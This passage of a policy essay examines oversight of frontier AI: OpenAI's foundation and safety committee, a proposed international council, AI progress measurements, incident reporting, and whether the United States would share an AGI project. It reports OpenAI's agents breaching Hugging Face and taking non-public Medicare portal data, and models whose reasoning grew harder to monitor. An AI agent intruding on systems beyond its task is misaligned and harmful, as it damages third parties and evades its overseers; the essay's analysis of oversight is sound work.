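On paper, the foundation is the much stronger of the two. Its main weakness is that most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so if the foundation wanted to replace that board, most of its directors would be voting to remove themselves. Fried thinks these directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, and says that Altman selected the current board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is better than earlier plans, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. But she doubts that people who serve on both boards can ignore the potential profits.

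The safety committee is more independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He seems to have become the second outside director about seven weeks before the deadline.

Christiano's appointment put a critic of the industry on OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI progress might lead to an irreversible loss of human control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk enough. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify. So far there is no well-documented case of the committee halting a release, so outsiders cannot yet judge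 OpenAI on that.

The committee also has to find out what is happening inside the company. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. He had also been the main technical contact for METR, an independent research group, when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures.

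The researchers replied in a letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they worked within the norms of the time, and that their abrupt dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, and a developer does have secrets it must protect. But frightened staff are a problem for the committee even if OpenAI's decision was justified, because committee members work part-time and see mostly what managers show them. They would learn more if any employee could contact them confidentially and the company could not punish anyone for doing so.

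The attorneys general of Delaware and California may prove the strongest outside check, since they can act against OpenAI if it breaks its commitments. Fried expects that OpenAI might ask them to relax the conditions if the structure hurt its chances of a good share price. Both are elected by voters in their own states, and people in other countries would have no part in deciding whether to relax the conditions either.

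### Designing an international council

The trustees and the foundation's directors choose their own successors. An international council would need outsiders to choose its members. Its founders could give that job to governments or professional bodies, or use a lottery.

Governments have the simplest claim to seats on an oversight council because they can sign the treaty, pay for the council and enforce its decisions at home. But they may send diplomats who follow instructions, and some governments do not represent their own people. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for workers' rights, limits governments' control by giving them only half of the 56 full seats on its Governing Body. Employers' and workers' groups hold a quarter each. A similar council for AI could include translators and nurses as well as ministries. The ILO is a limited precedent, however, because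 its conventions bind only the countries that ratify them.

A lottery would avoid one of the main difficulties with the all-affected principle, working out who a model will harm, because everyone in the world would have the same chance of selection. Lotteries were tried on a small scale in 2021, when the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change used them to pick 100 places around the world and then one person from each.

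Small groups chosen by lot are unlikely to include every country that matters. A random draw of 100 people from the world's population would include about 18 Indians and four Americans, with a 24 percent chance of no Filipino. A council of 15 chosen this way would have no American more than half the time, which the US government would probably not accept. A lottery would work better for filling a large assembly, which could then elect a few of its members to the council.

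Professional bodies, such as national academies of science, would choose people who understand the evidence. Suppose a specialist correctly judges whether a model is dangerous 80 percent of the time, and a member of the public does so 55 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three specialists would be right about 90 percent of the time, while a majority of 15 members of the public would be right about 65 percent of the time. It would take a panel of roughly 160 members of the public to match the three specialists.

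The specialists' errors probably would not be independent, however. Much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the few companies that build them, so many candidates would have worked for those companies or hope to. Three specialists who always made the same mistakes would be no better than one. Academies would also draw many of their candidates from rich countries.

Expertise matters less in deciding how much danger is acceptable. A specialist may estimate that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, but is no better qualified than a layperson to decide whether its benefits justify that chance. Members of the public can handle such questions if they have time and good advice. In 2016 and 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners before recommending that the country relax its ban on abortion. Two-thirds of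 voters approved the change in 2018. An AI council would face harder technical questions and might have much less time.

A technical panel could therefore estimate the risk and publish its reasoning as far as security allowed, and the council would decide whether to accept that risk. Suppose the council had 15 members, five each from governments, the lottery assembly and professional bodies. Any five members could delay a release once for 30 days, and ten could forbid it. Each group could then delay a release by itself, but forbidding one would require votes from at least two groups.

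Single fixed terms would protect the members' independence. Judges of the International Criminal Court serve for nine years and generally cannot stand again, so they do not need to please the governments that elected them. Members chosen by lot would need shorter terms, because most people cannot leave their work and families for nine years. A treaty could allow removal only for misconduct, fund the council through a fixed charge on developers, and bar former members from working for a developer for two years.

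The council would also need the right to see test results before each release, and its own staff inside the companies to check them. This would be the hardest power for governments to grant, since the results might reveal how to build a weapon. Some members would have to pass security checks, which the host government could use to exclude people it disliked. As a compromise, the whole council could choose a few cleared members to examine the secret material and report their conclusions to the others.

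An international council would have one advantage over OpenAI's board in 2023 if its authority covered every frontier developer in the member countries. When the board fired Sam Altman, Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff because the board had no power over Microsoft. Under such a council, researchers who resigned over a halted release would face the same rules at any other frontier developer in those countries. They could avoid the rules only by moving to a country outside the treaty, and investors could move their money there too.

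## Whether non-technical bodies can keep pace

Most members of an international council would never have trained an AI model. A nurse chosen by lottery would not know how to read the results of a safety test, and neither would most diplomats or company directors. Sceptics doubt that such people can supervise a technology that changes every month. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems improve so much between meetings that members always make decisions about the last generation.
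2. Members know only what the developer tells them.
3. Members cannot judge technical evidence, even when they have all of it.

If all three are true, a non-technical body must either delay every decision or approve whatever the developer proposes. It might still cope if it faced only one or two of these problems. Jurors have no training in forensic science and hear most of their evidence from two sides that want opposite verdicts. Trials still work tolerably well because the facts of the case do not change while the jury deliberates and each side can challenge the other's experts.

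### How much changes between meetings

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR times skilled people on a set of mainly software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every four to five months.

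METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about three months since 2024. Other estimates from 2026, including those of Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, are close to four months.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table shows how much it would grow between meetings.

| Time between meetings | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
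|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Three months | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 4.0 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 16 times | 8.0 times | 3.3 times |

Suppose a council meets every January, and the best model can do 12 hours of work at its first meeting. At four months per doubling, the best model at the next meeting could do 96 hours, or about twelve working days. With quarterly meetings, the figure would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between meetings. To keep that growth to about 10 percent, members would have to meet every 17 days.

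These figures extrapolate a disputed trend that is based on rough measurements. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and they can't keep raising that share at the same rate.

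Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's tasks need a clear result, while real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of research tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

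Naam is probably right that these measures exaggerate how useful AI is in an office. But a council would worry most about misuse and loss of control, and some of the most dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, have a clear test of success. A benchmark of clear-cut tasks may therefore be a better guide to what a model could do in an attack than to whether it could run a research project.

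The sceptic's premise about speed is therefore plausible, but it matters only for decisions that depend on current models' capabilities. A council that decided in January how large a chance of mass death was acceptable would not need to reconsider in April just because models had improved. But a limit of 10²⁶ training operations would soon cover models that nobody had in mind when they chose it.

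Bodies can also meet outside their regular schedule. The committee that sets American interest rates has eight regular meetings a year, but in March 2020 it cut rates at two unscheduled meetings 12 days apart. It could react quickly because its staff watch the markets every day and anyone can see prices fall, but an AI council would need somebody to tell it that there was an emergency.

### When outsiders hear of an incident

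Two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026 show how long this can take. In June one of its agents obtained non-public data from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and in July its agents breached Hugging Face. The dates come from Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026), Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

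| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI detected or recorded it | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |
| Days from the end of the intrusion to OpenAI's notice | 7 | 83 |

Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and alerted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, according to a Reuters report in Mint, *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. An OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

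In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. Its email then sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email and exactly three months after the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI says its agent did not access patients' records.

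In the Medicare case, late information was a bigger problem than infrequent meetings. OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for most of the delay, so even a fully candid company could not have told its council during that time. A council that met every week would have learned of the breach no sooner than one that met every quarter.

In July a spokesperson said that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident, according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. Published accounts do not report when the committee first heard of either incident, or whether anyone told it about the warning signs in May. The committee's power to halt a release is of little use if its members don't know that something has gone wrong.

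Warnings can also stop with management. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time, and the employees say no extra protection followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took all such reports seriously. It is unclear whether anyone passed the warning on to the directors.

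The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 also complained of a lack of candour. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. If her account is right, even a senior engineer inside the company could not rely on what he told her.

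### What people without technical training can judge

Meta's Oversight Board has the longest record of any non-technical body that reviews a technology company's decisions. Its roughly 20 members are mostly lawyers, journalists and human rights advocates, and include a former prime minister of Denmark. They rely on a permanent staff and hire outside specialists, for example to explain what a phrase means in a particular dialect. Five members usually draft a decision, and a majority of the whole board must approve it.

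Meta's Oversight Board works slowly and takes few cases. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals from users and published 12 decisions. A standard case can take up to 90 days. In December 2023 the board used a faster procedure for the first time and decided two cases about posts on the Israel-Hamas war in 12 days.

By the end of 2025 the board had also made more than 300 non-binding recommendations on general policy, and by the board's own count Meta had implemented about three-quarters of them. That is better than one might expect for advice that a company can ignore. But the count treats a small change in wording the same as a major change of policy, and Meta is more likely to accept recommendations it can adopt with little sacrifice.

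Facebook's Oversight Board has done best on questions of fairness. In 2021 it agreed that the company had been right to suspend Donald Trump, but objected that Facebook's own rules did not include indefinite suspension as a penalty. The members needed no engineering knowledge to reach that judgement. Facebook then replaced the indefinite suspension with a two-year one.

They did much worse when they depended on the company for facts. Facebook told the board that cross-check, a programme that gave extra review to posts by prominent users, affected only "a small number of decisions". In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that it covered at least 5.8 million users. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and published its opinion on the programme about fifteen months later, in December 2022. Meta can also leave the board out. In January 2025 it ended its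 American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised the company for announcing the change hastily and outside its regular procedure.

Ordinary citizens have also deliberated about AI, though never with the power to stop a model. In 2019 researchers and Britain's data protection regulator organised two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors heard from expert witnesses and considered whether accuracy or the ability to explain decisions mattered more when an AI system could not have both. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, reports that jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

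It was sensible to distinguish between patients and job applicants, since a patient mainly wants to recover, while a rejected applicant wants to know why. The thirty-six participants in England showed that people with no technical background can work through a difficult trade-off in a week if they have good advice, though the group was too small to show what the world thinks.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a larger exercise in October 2023, a deliberative poll with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. A comparison group answers without deliberating. Majorities in every country accepted chatbots that behave like humans or use past conversations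 to improve their answers, as long as users know about it.

Meta paid for the exercise and chose its subject, product design, which outsiders have the weakest claim to decide. The poll also cannot show whether participants were right, because its questions had no correct answers. No experiment has tested whether lay members with expert support can recognise a dangerous model. The sceptic's premise about judgement has therefore not been refuted for technical questions, but it does not hold for questions about what people value.

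### Limits fixed in advance

A council can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which test result will stop a training run or a release. Its members can take months to choose the limit, and they don't have to meet when a model reaches it.

Finke recommends a similar sequence for a treaty that caps computing power. The cap would apply for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. A date is easy to verify, and states are used to agreements that run for a set term. But developers who expected the cap to lapse could use that period to prepare for a burst of training, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure.

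A capability limit must also be set below the dangerous level, because a model keeps improving until it is halted. If evaluators test a model every three months and need another month to halt it, the model could improve for four months after the last test it passed. The limit must then be 40 percent of the dangerous level if capability doubles every three months, half if it doubles every four, and about two-thirds if it doubles every seven.

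Uncertain or missing measurements make this harder. Suppose the limit had been a time horizon of 24 hours. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of its interval was 66 hours, so the rule would have to specify which number counted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR may measure some models late or skip them because it has too few people. The limit can't be triggered without a test result, so the rule should treat an unmeasured model as over the limit.

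Somebody also has to declare that a model has reached the limit. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after METR's study of the company that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. An outsider's reading of the policy does not stop the company. The company can also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A council should therefore leave the declaration to somebody independent and allow no change to the limit without its own consent.

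Fixed rules work best for reporting incidents, where the dispute is mostly about time. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a personal data breach. If the same deadline had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

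Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. According to VandeHei and Allen, the White House declared in October 2026 that AI companies must report security incidents and remedy any harm, and its Super Intelligence Force called this "not optional". President Trump had endorsed voluntary oversight only weeks earlier.

### Technical staff and evaluators inside companies

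Members who cannot judge evidence themselves can hire experts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the technical bodies proposed by the three company heads who published plans for regulation in 2026. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which the American brokerage industry funds and the government oversees. His proposed body would begin with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman proposes a body modeled on the IAEA.

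At the IAEA, technical inspectors establish the facts and a political board of 35 governments decides what to do. In November 2003 the inspectors reported that Iran had repeatedly broken its obligations, but the board did not formally find it in non-compliance until September 2005. The governments had the evidence but disagreed about the consequences, so expert staff alone would not have made them faster.

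Staff can also become the real decision-makers, because members who cannot follow a report will tend to accept its recommendation. Many of the people qualified to write these reports will have worked for a developer. Finke suggests asking experts narrow questions as a partial remedy. A panel could stay closer to the evidence if it were asked whether a particular safeguard worked. Judging whether AI was safe enough would require it to decide how to weigh mass unemployment against the loss of human control, and governments might reasonably disagree with its weights.

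Staff in a Geneva office would still depend on the developer for information, while evaluators working inside the company would depend on it less. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic then agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal systems. OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit.

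Anthropic put its own acceleration at 1.7 times in a document published with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae. METR's study of the company, which could include models Anthropic had not yet released, put it at 1.9. A body that judges progress by the products on sale will be behind the developers, however often it meets.

The same study shows how a company can limit what others learn. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before METR published its report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help rival developers move faster. This is a serious reason that a safety advocate might accept, but it leaves readers dependent on METR's judgement. METR also says OpenAI redacted some of its findings from the pilot. A council's security-cleared members could read the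 full version, which would solve part of the problem.

Anthropic's agreement also excludes the designs, or architectures, of its models. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say they had warned that some new designs could make systems harder to understand and control. An evaluator who cannot see a design may struggle to tell whether it has that effect.

Evaluators are also limited by how few staff they have. METR has about 30, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*. California's law covers an estimated five to eight companies, so METR could assign four to six people to each only if it did nothing else. METR takes no money from the companies it tests, but it receives free computing credits from them. Evaluators also need a company's permission to enter its building. Unless a law or treaty guarantees access, the company can withdraw permission after an unwelcome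 finding.

Evaluators inside OpenAI might have helped in the Hugging Face case. If they had seen the warning signs in May and had been free to call a member of the Safety and Security Committee, the committee would have had more than six weeks to act. The evaluators would have had more trouble finding the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered only after reviewing billions of test and training runs.

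### Audits, delay and help from AI

An audit checks a company's claims after the fact, usually once a year. If capability on METR's measure doubles every four months, models would be up to eight times more capable by the next annual audit. Audits are therefore better suited to checking procedures, such as whether staff can report concerns or whether monitoring covers every test, than to assessing the danger of a particular model.

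The usual weakness of audits is that the company's managers choose the auditor. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress took the choice of auditor away from managers and gave it to a committee of independent directors. A council for AI could go further by choosing and paying the auditors itself.

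Under a default of delay, a model stays unreleased until the council has the evidence it needs, which gives the developer a reason to supply that evidence quickly. American drug regulation works this way, but the regulator's target for a standard review is ten months. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it would grow nearly sixfold in that time. A council that took as long would probably decide only after the developer had abandoned the model for a better one.

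A delay would also not stop the company from using the model internally. Anthropic's researchers work with models that the public cannot buy, and METR thinks such work explains most of the company's acceleration. To slow that acceleration, a council would have to control internal use as well, which would mean monitoring the daily work of thousands of researchers. Delay can also harm people, such as patients who would have had a better diagnosis, and nobody reports those harms as incidents.

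AI systems could help members read the evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records, more than any group of people could read, for misbehaviour by its agents. According to Information Age, the search took around 7,000 processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. Few councils could afford that, but an AI system could help on a smaller scale by summarising a safety report in plain language, translating it for a member who reads only Portuguese, or pointing out that a developer had changed its account since the last meeting.

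The best AI system for summarizing the documents may belong to the company under review. Members could use a competitor's model or compare several, although models that learned from similar data may make similar mistakes. They could also check summaries against the original documents. If one in ten of a summary's claims were wrong, a random check of 30 claims would find at least one error 96 percent of the time. The check would not reveal important facts that the summary left out.

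### Which decisions to keep and which to delegate

A non-technical body can make a decision well if the answer depends mainly on what people value and stays valid for months. It should delegate decisions that depend on measurement or must be made within days.

| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How large a chance of catastrophe to accept | The council, in advance | Experts have no special authority over how much risk others should bear |
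| Which uses of AI to forbid | The council, with legal and technical advice | The answer does not change each time models improve |
| Whom to compensate, and how much | The council, using economists' estimates | Members can judge fairness as well as an engineer can |
| Which tests to run, and how large a margin to leave | Technical staff | A poor test can make a dangerous model look safe |
| Whether a model has reached a limit | Independent evaluators | The answer depends on noisy measurements |
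| Whether to halt a model in an emergency | An official on duty, with the council reviewing the decision within days | Waiting for a meeting could be too late |
| When to report an incident | Nobody, because a fixed deadline applies | Discretion invites delay |
| Whether to resume after a halt | The council, on the evaluators' report | It has to weigh the remaining danger against the benefits |

A model might stay under every limit and still alarm the evaluators by doing something nobody had thought to test for. The official on duty could then halt it for 30 days while the staff prepared a report. At four months per doubling, the time horizon of other developers' models would grow by about 19 percent in that time, which is a modest disadvantage to accept for a considered decision. The official would also need protection from dismissal for a halt that proved unnecessary, or few people would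 dare to order one.

The council would still have to choose its technical staff without being able to check their work. It could ask them to write down a forecast before each important test, then compare the forecasts with the results. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. A nurse on the council could see that his forecast had been too low without understanding how either estimate was made. She could not score a forecast of catastrophe this way, because she would have no past catastrophes of that kind to compare it with.

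## Whether the leading state would join and stay

Any form of joint control needs the consent of the country that hosts the strongest developers, which for now is the United States. The US government can already tax, regulate or take over these companies, so by joining a treaty it would give up control in return for benefits it might get anyway. Its partners would also have to trust it not to seize the project once it had succeeded. This is a commitment problem, in which a government cannot make others believe its promise because it will later gain by breaking it.

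### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose an AGI project costs $1 trillion, and the United States has a 70 percent chance of success alone or an 85 percent chance with its allies' chips and researchers. In a joint project, the United States would own 52 percent and the other eight founders together would own 15 percent, as in MacAskill's plan. Each partner would pay in proportion to its share. The table gives the average results if a successful project is worth $1.8 trillion or $3 trillion.

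| | Worth $1.8 trillion | Worth $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| American profit from going alone | $260 billion | $1,100 billion |
| American profit from joining | $276 billion | $806 billion |
| Extra American gain from seizing a successful project | $864 billion | $1,440 billion |
| Chance of seizure at which the eight allies stop expecting a profit | 35% | 61% |

The United States would gain slightly by joining a project that barely covers its costs, but lose heavily by joining a very profitable one. It would keep its promise not to seize the project only if it would lose more from a seizure, for example in trade, than it gained. The allies could expect a profit even if they thought a seizure quite likely. But they would also have given up their own frontier training, so they would lose much more than their investment if a seizure happened.

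In the plan that Forethought published, MacAskill considers how American leaders might see AI. They might think it will matter about as much as electricity did, or they might expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. He thinks cost-sharing would count for more in the electricity scenario, which he considers more likely. But he thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an explosion, because frightened allies would then make stronger threats. The table suggests that the project would depend almost entirely on those threats in that case, since Washington would have the least interest in sharing.

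The United States might also be able to leave lawfully. Finke surveyed weapons and environmental treaties and found that they mainly set out how a single state may withdraw. For a cap on computing power, he recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Partners in a joint project would want much longer notice, because the host would keep the buildings, the chips and most of the staff.

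MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally can't leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A state can plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee, and the parties to a treaty to build AGI would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen it. The law would therefore favour the allies if the leading state tried to leave, but they would need a way to enforce it. Finke assumes that states will comply mainly to protect their reputations unless they hold keys to one another's data centres, but a government that expected AGI to make it dominant might not care much about its reputation.

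### Iran's stake in Eurodif

France refused to deliver fuel to Iran, a foreign partner in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France. France and several other European countries had set up the company in 1973, and Iran invested soon afterwards. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, France would host and run the plant, while the partners helped to finance it and bought its fuel. French law alone governed the plant, and the partners had no access to the technology. Urenco's three governments, by contrast, had a treaty, and each had a veto.

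In 1974 the shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build Eurodif's enrichment plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the plant's output, and Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. Iran held its stake in Eurodif through Sofidif, a French-Iranian company. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which owned 25 percent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect share was also 10 percent.

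Iran broke the agreement first. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the shah's nuclear programme and stopped paying. The French companies Eurodif and Sofidif demanded money. According to the law report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, a Paris court provisionally froze nine billion francs that France owed Iran on the loan, as security for the companies' claims. Iran claimed sovereign immunity, but in 1984 France's highest court ruled that this immunity did not always protect money committed to the commercial deal in dispute.

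The two governments later agreed to go to arbitration, and France agreed to repay $330 million, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*. They had almost settled the rest of the dispute in July 1991 when Iran, which had regained interest in nuclear power, asked for enriched uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites French newspaper reports that France refused and that Iran had no working nuclear power station that could use the uranium. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990.

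Under the settlement at the end of 1991, Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. If that total includes the $330 million, and France paid it in 1986, Iran earned about 3 percent a year while American prices rose by about 6 percent a year. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. Iran kept its shares, but the 1991 agreements gave it no right to take enriched uranium. In 2007 France blocked Iran's dividend under United Nations sanctions.

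France had reasonable grounds for refusing Iran the fuel. Iran had defaulted, the contract had a fixed term, and without a working nuclear power station Iran had no obvious civilian use for the fuel. A joint committee of all the partners might also have refused, but France did not need to ask one. But Iran has cited the refusal ever since as a reason to enrich uranium itself.

Access to the models would matter to a partner in an AI project as fuel did to a partner in Eurodif. Courts and arbitrators can award money, which Iran eventually got, but a country that had relied on a model for its hospitals or its defence would need the model itself, and quickly. A larger shareholding would not solve this. Orano, the French company that inherited Eurodif, owns 63.4 percent of a uranium mine in Niger, but Niger's government took over the mine's operations after a coup. World Nuclear News' *Tribunal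 decision supports Orano in Somaïr dispute* reports that an international tribunal ruled for Orano over the sale of the mine's uranium, but a ruling cannot put Orano's managers back in charge. Partners in an AI project would be safer if they held something physical. MacAskill's shutdown switches and divided model weights are meant to provide that, though they have technical faults.

### What allies could offer or threaten

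The first inducement MacAskill lists is money. The eight allies would contribute 15 percent of the cost of a $1 trillion project, or $150 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic alone expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so the United States has little need of its allies' money while private investors are willing to provide this much. The offer would become more attractive if AI share prices collapsed.

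He also expects researchers from allied countries to grow uneasy about building AGI for a single dominant power, and American researchers to prefer an international project to a purely government one. He thinks they would then tolerate stricter security. That would matter because, according to Belfield, working at the highest security levels can involve windowless rooms, vetting of people's finances and sexual preferences, and needing permission to travel to conferences.

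The allies could also threaten to ban their citizens from working on American projects. But democracies seldom stop people from working abroad, and many of the researchers affected could become American citizens. The threat would mainly deter people who had not yet moved.

The allies' control over chips is a much stronger source of leverage. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. MacAskill suggests governments could promise the project first claim on chips and encourage ASML and TSMC to expand. American companies already buy much of this output, so first claim would help most during a shortage.

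Withholding supplies would hurt the United States more than withdrawing an offer of money. A Dutch embargo would work slowly, because chip factories already have their machines and would at first lack only spare parts and engineers. A South Korean embargo on memory could delay new AI chips within months, although the American company Micron also makes memory.

But the United States could retaliate. ASML gets an essential component, the light source, from its own subsidiary in San Diego. Belfield notes that the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace that protection. This reliance also makes it implausible that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would threaten to sell to China instead, as MacAskill suggests suppliers could. Taiwan would not be a founder in his plan. The allies' leverage will also shrink if American subsidies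 move chip production to the United States.

A more ordinary threat would be for the eight allies to close their markets. Their economies are together about two-thirds the size of the American one, so their customers are worth a great deal to a developer. But their own companies would then lose the best models. The US government has also shown that it will sacrifice foreign sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. Access to Fable 5 was restored within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

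MacAskill adds that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. China might do this, though Germany and Canada are very unlikely to. Belfield thinks an American project would frighten China less if it included allies, because a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack without them noticing. This may be the best reason for Washington to share, since it could not buy that reassurance with money. Including allies would reassure China only if it believed that they knew what the project was doing and could object.

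MacAskill says the threats may not need to be very credible, because his plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions. That is fair, but weak threats might win the allies only a minority of the votes, and perhaps a say in major decisions. They would not make the United States hand over its switches. He proposes that the allies form a coalition before they approach Washington, which would at least stop the United States from making a separate deal with each of them.

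### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's partnership would require less of the United States. Its members would be the US and democratic allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and France. Governments and companies would fund it jointly, starting with a single pilot project. If the pilot succeeded, they would fund a larger data centre and a new model every one or two years, so no government would have to commit the whole cost at the start.

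Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. All of these could lead to deadlock or let other members outvote the United States, so he expects the US government to make the decisions. It would inform or consult the allies, who could complain or leave. The allies would share the costs and the products, but the data centres would be in the United States, under the protection of its security agencies.

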